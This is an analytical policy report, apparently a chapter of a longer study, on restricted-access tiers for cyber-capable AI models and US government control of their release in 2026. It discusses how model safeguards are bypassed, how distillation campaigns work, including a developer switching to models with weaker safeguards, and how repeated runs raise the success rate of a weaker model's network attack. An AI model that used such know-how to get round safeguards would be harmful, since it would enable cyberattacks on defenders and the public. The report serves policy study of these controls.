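When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the public could not use any of the model's abilities, including those unrelated to security. In June, Anthropic avoided this by splitting the successor into Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted customers, as it has done with later versions. Fable 5 blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. An Anthropic product manager called the launch safeguards deliberately conservative and said they might block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

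OpenAI instead trained separate Cyber models, and its own figures suggest that removing the filter from GPT-5.6 Sol would not have been enough. Sol is protected both by this filter, which screens requests, and by its training, which makes it refuse some requests even without the filter. Blue access removed the filter, but the share of advanced attack requests that Sol completed rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. By contrast, when Anthropic changed the safeguards on Opus 5.5, the same model went from no successes to 34 in 50. The two companies used different tests, but more of Anthropic's protection seems to sit outside the model.

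The shared model carries a greater risk if the safeguards fail, because someone who gets past Fable's safeguards has the full abilities of Mythos, while someone who gets past those on GPT-5.6 Sol still lacks the specialist training of GPT-5.6-Cyber. The protection from a separate model depends on the gap in capability between the two models, which was small at first. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. By November the gap had grown, and GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test on websites, compared with 32% for Astra. As the separate model becomes more specialized, it protects more, but defenders without access to it also lose more.

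Both companies also share a model's results without giving people direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. OpenAI lets approved security firms build its models into products for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This indirect access probably helps a small hospital more than a place in a tier would, because the hospital is unlikely to have staff who could use an unrestricted model. It is less useful to a researcher whose work the product's designers did not foresee.

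### Why membership grew

Glasswing roughly quadrupled in size in its first two months, though even by Anthropic's account the danger had not fallen. When Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, it said that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

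A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. This conflicts less with its earlier decision than it seems to. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable it gave up much of the precision by blocking harmless security work as well as dangerous work.

Demand was strong. Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that defenders were also running into high refusal rates on models from several companies. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was a response to similar complaints about its predecessor. Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools.

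Better controls made some of the later expansion safer by reducing the chance that a given customer would misuse the model. By August, Anthropic had new filters and could offer scans in which customers never dealt with the model directly. But neither the June nor the August announcement reported a measured fall in misuse, and the models kept getting more capable. Demand and the expectation that rivals would soon catch up explain the timing of the expansion better than falling risk does.

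OpenAI's membership is harder to track because the company reported thousands of verified individuals in April and "thousands" of security professionals in November, which could mean rapid growth or almost none. Its rules for the top tier also became stricter. Approved individuals could have Red access in August, but by late November individuals could no longer apply for it, although some kept it as an exception.

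### Who decides who may defend themselves

In its April announcement, OpenAI objected to Anthropic's approach without naming the company, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The Standard reported this alongside Anthropic's reason for its strict limits, which was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

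OpenAI argued that a list of organizations whose failure would harm millions of people would favour large companies and leave out small ones, which attackers also target. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria that anyone could try to meet, with automated checks in place of individual decisions. It also argued that existing models could already help attackers, so defenders should not have to wait for a better model.

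Anthropic's approach makes more sense when few places are available and granting each one is risky. A company can examine 50 organizations closely, and fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects many people who never use the model. An identity check takes much less work, but it confirms who an applicant is and reveals little about what that person will do. A program with thousands of members also gives attackers thousands of accounts to steal, which is presumably why OpenAI added the hardware keys.

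OpenAI's process was always more centralized than its objection to central decisions implied, since OpenAI wrote the criteria and ran the checks. Its current criteria also leave it plenty of discretion. They include "risk considerations" and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, and OpenAI states that approval is not automatic. Anthropic moved in the other direction when it opened Defense Access to applications from individuals. Both companies now let individuals apply for a defensive tier and accept only organizations for offensive testing, so the April disagreement is now mostly about how strict the defensive tier should be.

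Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because the limits hinder defenders but not attackers. It is weaker for tasks that only a model like GPT-6 Cyber can do, because attackers who rely on open-weight models can't do them either.

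## Government decisions about who may use a model

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. That month the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to withhold a new release from the general public. It was also preparing a classified test to determine which future models it should see before anyone else. An earlier administration had instead tried a published rule that distinguished between countries.

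### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy practically none. Each remaining country, such as Poland, Switzerland, India or Brazil, could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Data-centre operators that met security conditions could apply to exceed the caps.

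The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies based in the top group could keep such weights in most of the world. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one.

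The control on weights followed the logic of structured access, restricting the weights file but not hosted access to the model. A bank in Brazil could not have installed a restricted model on its own servers, but it could have kept using the model through the developer's website.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Since the main limits never took effect, nobody knows how well the country groups would have separated dangerous customers from harmless ones. The complaint about second-tier status points to a drawback of sorting countries into tiers, since a government has to tell each friendly country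 where it ranks.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no country groups and no threshold. British and Japanese customers lost access, although the Diffusion Rule had placed them in the top group. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States. American export-control law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border.

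Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because a company that sells access online rarely knows its customers' nationalities. It restored some access on 26 June, and the shutdown ended after about 18 days. De Mooy (2026) counts 19 days in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

The directive treated the two models alike, although Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Fable, the public version. That would make sense if the government no longer trusted Fable's safeguards, which fits an account from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He said the government imposed export controls on Anthropic two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model that the government considered compromised. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) took this from The Next Web, which had no independent confirmation. The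 Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so Michael's account needs support from another source.

Even if he is right about the danger, nationality was a poor criterion for deciding who could have access. As written, the directive shut out a security team at a British hospital but let an American criminal keep his account. Anthropic's decision to switch everything off ended this unequal treatment, but it also cut off every legitimate user.

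Restricting a model by name avoids relying on a measured threshold, which can stop tracking the risk and invite disputes about whether a model has crossed it. But the restriction doesn't cover the next model, or an equally capable one from another company, so officials have to make a new decision each time, and this kind of tier probably becomes outdated faster than any other.

### What Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

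President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the directive. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computers, but Section 3 creates a tier.

Section 3(a) gave the departments of Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that assesses what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not otherwise define a covered frontier model, so the category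 depends entirely on the classified process. It concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help build a biological weapon would not qualify.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might receive access.

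The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public gets access later still. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, and that omission mattered within a month.

Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and a later draft had a 90-day window.

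The general provisions at the end of the order leave intact the powers that other laws give to government departments, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. They also state that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director's decision, or an organization that fails to become a trusted partner, cannot use the order to challenge that outcome in court.

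### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first practical test of these arrangements, five weeks before the framework was completed. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but after it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both his post and the company's announcement.

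Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the group. OpenAI's announcement mentions trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. The Associated Press wrote that the administration had approved the customers, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

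The restriction lasted 12 days and fell entirely between the release to partners and the release to the public, the stage for which the order sets no time limit or procedure. De Mooy describes the process as informal, without published criteria or defined timelines. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials needed to find out about GPT-5.6, or whether they found it. Officials may have discovered a danger that OpenAI then fixed, or they may just have had no further reason to wait.

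### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is permission that someone must have before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. On paper, Order 14409 does not require one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes the arrangement as stopping short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

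Critics on the right and left think the policy as written is misleading. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation says he predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary preapproval regime. He regards the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, once the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, no company could treat a request as optional.

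The main legal argument on the other side, published in Just Security, is that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system by executive order. It would have needed an existing statute or a new one, and the order invokes none. Without a statute, courts would soon block such a system.

This is convincing about a formal permit system, but it does not cover the June directive against Anthropic, which was issued under export-control powers that have their own statute. The Center for American Progress calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the no-licensing clause. Strictly, it wasn't, because the clause limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and the order leaves the Commerce Department's other powers alone. That reading is worse for the companies because it means the clause does not protect them from the measure they have most reason to fear. A lawsuit is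 not much help either to a developer whose product is off the market. Anthropic's models were back before most courts would have heard a full argument.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June 2026. It is less certain that the term describes a lasting system, because the evidence is one company that the government stopped and another that it delayed. The threat remained some months later, when Michael said in an interview that the government could use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate.

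Many of the critics accept that a government may need to hold back a model. De Mooy calls security review before release "reasonable in principle", and the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The center wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The critics object that the present arrangement has much of the force of a licensing system without the usual protections for applicants, such as published criteria or a right of appeal. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

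An arrangement that depends on officials' discretion is also open to abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the choice of trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. This doesn't prove that the June directive was a reprisal, but without a published standard to compare it with, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether it was.

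### What a secret line hides

To judge whether a tier still tracks risk, outsiders need to know its threshold and which models have crossed it. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA's threshold were success in half of all runs of a simulated 32-step network attack. If that threshold were public and a downloadable model later reached it, any security researcher could point out that the tier no longer kept the ability out of reach. Researchers could also point out if a new defence made the simulated attack useless against real networks. They can do neither when the threshold is classified, and learn at most that a release was delayed, if the company or a journalist tells them.

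There is a case for some secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is otherwise critical of the order, but notes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact test could also train its model to fall just short. And the NSA can revise a classified threshold without public rulemaking, so the threshold could in principle keep pace with the technology better than the EU's fixed 10^25. The word "maintain" in clause (a) suggests that the drafters expected revisions. But the order sets no date for one, and Hickok points out that it requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the government's own auditors.

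The government can keep the test secret without hiding everything else. De Mooy compares this with older export controls, under which the government published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, but classified its methods of assessment. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. This would restore some outside checking, though a screen based on computing power would have all the weaknesses of the compute thresholds already in force. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that he could see good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The administration withheld more than classification required. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework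 itself is unpublished but not classified.

A separate weakness is that the NSA's director applies a standard that his own agency helps to write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the necessary expertise can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, check the evaluations. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This looks like a practical compromise, because somebody outside the NSA could examine the test while it stayed secret. To catch erosion, though, the centres would have to repeat their checks regularly and compare the threshold with models from outside the programme.

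### The framework in December 2026

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later, officials presented it to selected companies at the White House. Most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about those meetings.

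Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and the models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. The company's own employees would have limited access, which would be a real constraint because AI companies often use new models internally before selling them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that many earlier governance proposals did not cover such internal use.

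If the reports are accurate, the state-of-the-art condition defines covered models relative to the current frontier. As the frontier advances, older models drop out of the category without anyone revising a number, which prevents the build-up of outdated models that the EU's threshold will produce. But a model can still be dangerous after a better one appears. A company whose model is slightly behind the frontier might not have to submit it, even if the model could break into a bank. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

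In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported their argument that secrecy favours the biggest developers, who have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source ones, who mostly have not. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, Michael promised to publish a separate document listing the laws that already apply to AI companies, but there was no sign of the framework by early December. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September covers audits and internal controls, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers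 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions only deadlines for those.

Congress may yet force a decision. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's technology policy. Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian agency oversee frontier models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

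The framework does not cover open-weight models. According to Axios, it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. Mitchell reported that officials told industry in August they might add open-weight models later. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so 30 days of testing beforehand would be most useful for the models the framework leaves out. The exemption may have done little harm so far in the United States, where, by Michael's own assessment, no open-weight model has yet reached the frontier. It also spares small developers a review they might not be able to afford, although some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with what looks like government approval.

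Foreign developers are outside the framework because it relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". The best Chinese models are also largely open-weight, so they would fall outside the framework even if their developers wanted to cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures the administration has considered. It could put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. It could let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, or it could issue an official warning against using them. All of these would mainly affect American businesses that follow the law, and an attacker who had downloaded a model could keep using it.

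## How restricted capabilities reach other actors

People who are refused access to a restricted model can often get a similar capability another way. A developer can train its own model, from scratch or on a stronger model's outputs. A user can run a weaker model for longer or download an open-weight one, and a thief can copy the restricted model's weights. These routes differ greatly in cost, and a control that blocks one usually doesn't block the others.

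### Training a model independently

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve moves up and to the left, so the two effects occur together.

In one illustration, a large company, a developer with a moderate budget and an individual each keep their spending constant. At first, nobody can train a model with a dangerous "Capability X". The large company can do so after one round of improvements, the mid-sized developer after another, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company's models are well past X and may have a second dangerous ability that nobody else can reproduce.

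A leading developer keeps its advantage when efficiency improves equally for everyone. Suppose a large developer spends ten times as much as a small one, and better chips and algorithms then make everyone's spending ten times as effective. The small developer can now match what the large one could do at the start, but the large developer still has ten times as much effective compute.

Leading developers have moved further ahead by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Leading developers also share less of what they learn. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4, so its methods had to spread through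 leaks, parallel discovery and staff who changed jobs.

None of this helps a tier that restricts access to one particular capability. If a model can already break into a hospital's network, a better model elsewhere does little for the hospital unless somebody uses it to defend the network. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and latecomers have caught up.

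Independent training takes chips, data and capable engineers. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. Some specialized models cost far less. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth as many as GPT-3. At the 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, that much compute would cost about $70. Restricting chip exports can slow a foreign developer that needs a very large training run, but it can't stop anyone from training a model that small.

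Developers may get around chip controls even for large training runs. The White House says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

### How fast the required compute falls

Suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a fixed capability by g each year. If the capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

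C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

The result depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about its value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times (roughly 3) a year. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones that needed more compute to reach the same performance, and finds yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable". We use a rate of 60, which is well inside the 2-to-400 range, as a fast case.

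| Yearly gain | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 40 months |
| 3x | 2024 estimate quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rounded up | 25 months |
| 6x | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 15 months |
| 10x | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 12 months |
| 60x | Illustration within the same paper's range | 7 months |

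A capability that first takes 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would therefore take 10^25, the EU's threshold, after 25 months at the 3x rate and after 7 months at the 60x rate. The cost falls faster than the compute because chips also get cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost at the 3x rate would fall tenfold in about 19 months instead of 25.

The estimates differ partly because the gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that for runs of about 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade in which hardware improved 32-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.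 Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. A yearly average spreads the gains from these two changes evenly over time, so it is a poor guide to the next two years.

This also weakens the assumption in Pilz and colleagues' model that better algorithms benefit everyone equally. If the largest training runs gain the most, small developers will catch up more slowly than the model predicts.

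Comparisons between individual models, by contrast, can make progress look too fast. If two models released a month apart differed fivefold in compute, naively annualizing that difference would give a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million. The later model may also have been trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Its developer's compute would then look misleadingly low because the figure would leave out the compute someone else used to train the stronger model.

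### Distillation

A developer that distils a rival's model needs many of that model's answers, a decent model of its own to train on them, and enough chips and staff for the training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. The saving is hard to measure. US security agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation, but they give no corrected figure.

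American companies and officials made a series of accusations against Chinese developers in 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a letter of 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare.

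In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI made the same claim in a joint advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

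Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
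| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These numbers measure how much the companies used Claude, if Anthropic identified them correctly, but not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic says that Z.ai used many of its exchanges with Claude to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

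### What the accused say and what outsiders can check

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on the claims, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused the US government of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The companies said little, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation.

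The ministry has a point about double standards. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot offers its models openly, while Anthropic forbids such use and does not sell Claude in China. In defending distillation generally, the ministry also doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

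Outsiders can't check the exchange counts, which come from Anthropic's own records. The best independent evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them. This suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written, but it can't show how Moonshot got the text. Some of it could have come from conversations other people had posted online.

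*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and credited K3's technical innovations. Sceptics also doubted that Moonshot had had enough time. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) counts only 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's launch. However, 1 July was when Fable returned after the government-ordered shutdown, and the model had also been public for a few days in June. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but the short interval makes it unlikely that they account for most of K3's ability.

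The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

Chinese developers probably distilled American models on a large scale, since two companies and three agencies report it and K3's answers are consistent with it. How much of their progress this explains is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the disclosures by the agencies and Anthropic.

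### Whether access limits slow distillation

Distilling a model requires its answers, so a tier that withholds the model should make distillation harder. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also says that Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which Z.ai's employees thought had weaker safeguards. If this account is right, the skills were only as well protected as they were in the comparable model with the weakest safeguards.

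Tests of K3 offer some indirect support. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to exploit. K3 scored 32.2% and never gained full control of the target system. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards off, scored 76.2% and gained full control on 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned from Claude's general answers while Claude's safeguards kept the most dangerous ones out of the training data. That is plausible, but Moonshot may just have put less work into cyber skills.

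Anthropic, however, reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model's reasoning can help the student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The two findings are compatible if general reasoning provides part of an ability and examples of real attacks provide the rest. In that case, blocking dangerous answers would delay people distilling the model but not stop them.

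Developers can also look for the distillers themselves. Anthropic checks identities, bans accounts and shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. In October it said that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. The security agencies recommend that companies share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies would also let companies move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing why.

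All these measures work poorly against a developer that buys records of other people's conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime, another of the seven, obtained some of its data this way. Stopping this would mean controlling what every legitimate customer, and every service between the customer and Claude, does with Claude's answers.

Distillation doesn't remove the need for hardware. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still takes advanced chips and presents this as a reason to keep export controls, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Anthropic has long supported those controls, but its argument is sound as far as it goes, because a student model still has to be large enough to learn the teacher's capabilities. Kratsios conceded in an April memo that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's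 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### More computation at the time of use

A user can sometimes make up for having a weaker model by spending more to run it, for instance by having it attempt the same task many times.

K3's results on the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack show what this might buy. K3 completed the attack once in ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. If each run succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

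P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 runs give 90%. Those 22 runs would use up to 2.2 billion tokens, or $2,200 at an assumed price of $1 per million. But this value of q is based on one success in ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Repetition works best when a user can test the results privately, for instance when searching a copy of the software for flaws. A failed attempt against a live network may alert the defenders, a risk missing from the simulation because it had no active defence. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all.

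The main control is to limit access to computing power. A hosting company can restrict or investigate a customer who uses an unusual amount of it, and export rules can make chips scarcer abroad. Neither measure affects a user who already owns enough chips. However, large developers can also use extra computation, and they have more chips than almost anyone else, so a weaker actor who uses it will not necessarily catch up with them.

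### Open release

Open release is the cheapest route for the recipient, because the developer has already paid for the training. The recipient needs only a copy of the weights and a computer that can run them. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. The two institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive cyber operations even when left in place.

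Once a developer has published the weights, the remaining controls are on chips and hosting companies.

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group or a company could rent that many chips, but most individuals could not run the model at home. They could pay a hosting company to run it, but the company could then see their requests and refuse them. Hosts can also run short of chips. Moonshot suspended new registrations a few days after K3's launch because it lacked computing capacity.

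Running costs are a temporary obstacle, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model as well as to train it. The obstacle lasts longest for tasks that require many long runs and for users who can't risk a hosting provider seeing what they do.

Data matters when a downloaded model lacks a specialized skill and the user has to add it. Pilz and colleagues note that good data is crucial in many specialized fields. Needing data is a weak barrier in cybersecurity, where Z.ai reportedly built its training exercises from public collections of software flaws. It should be a stronger barrier in fields where only a few laboratories or companies hold the useful records.

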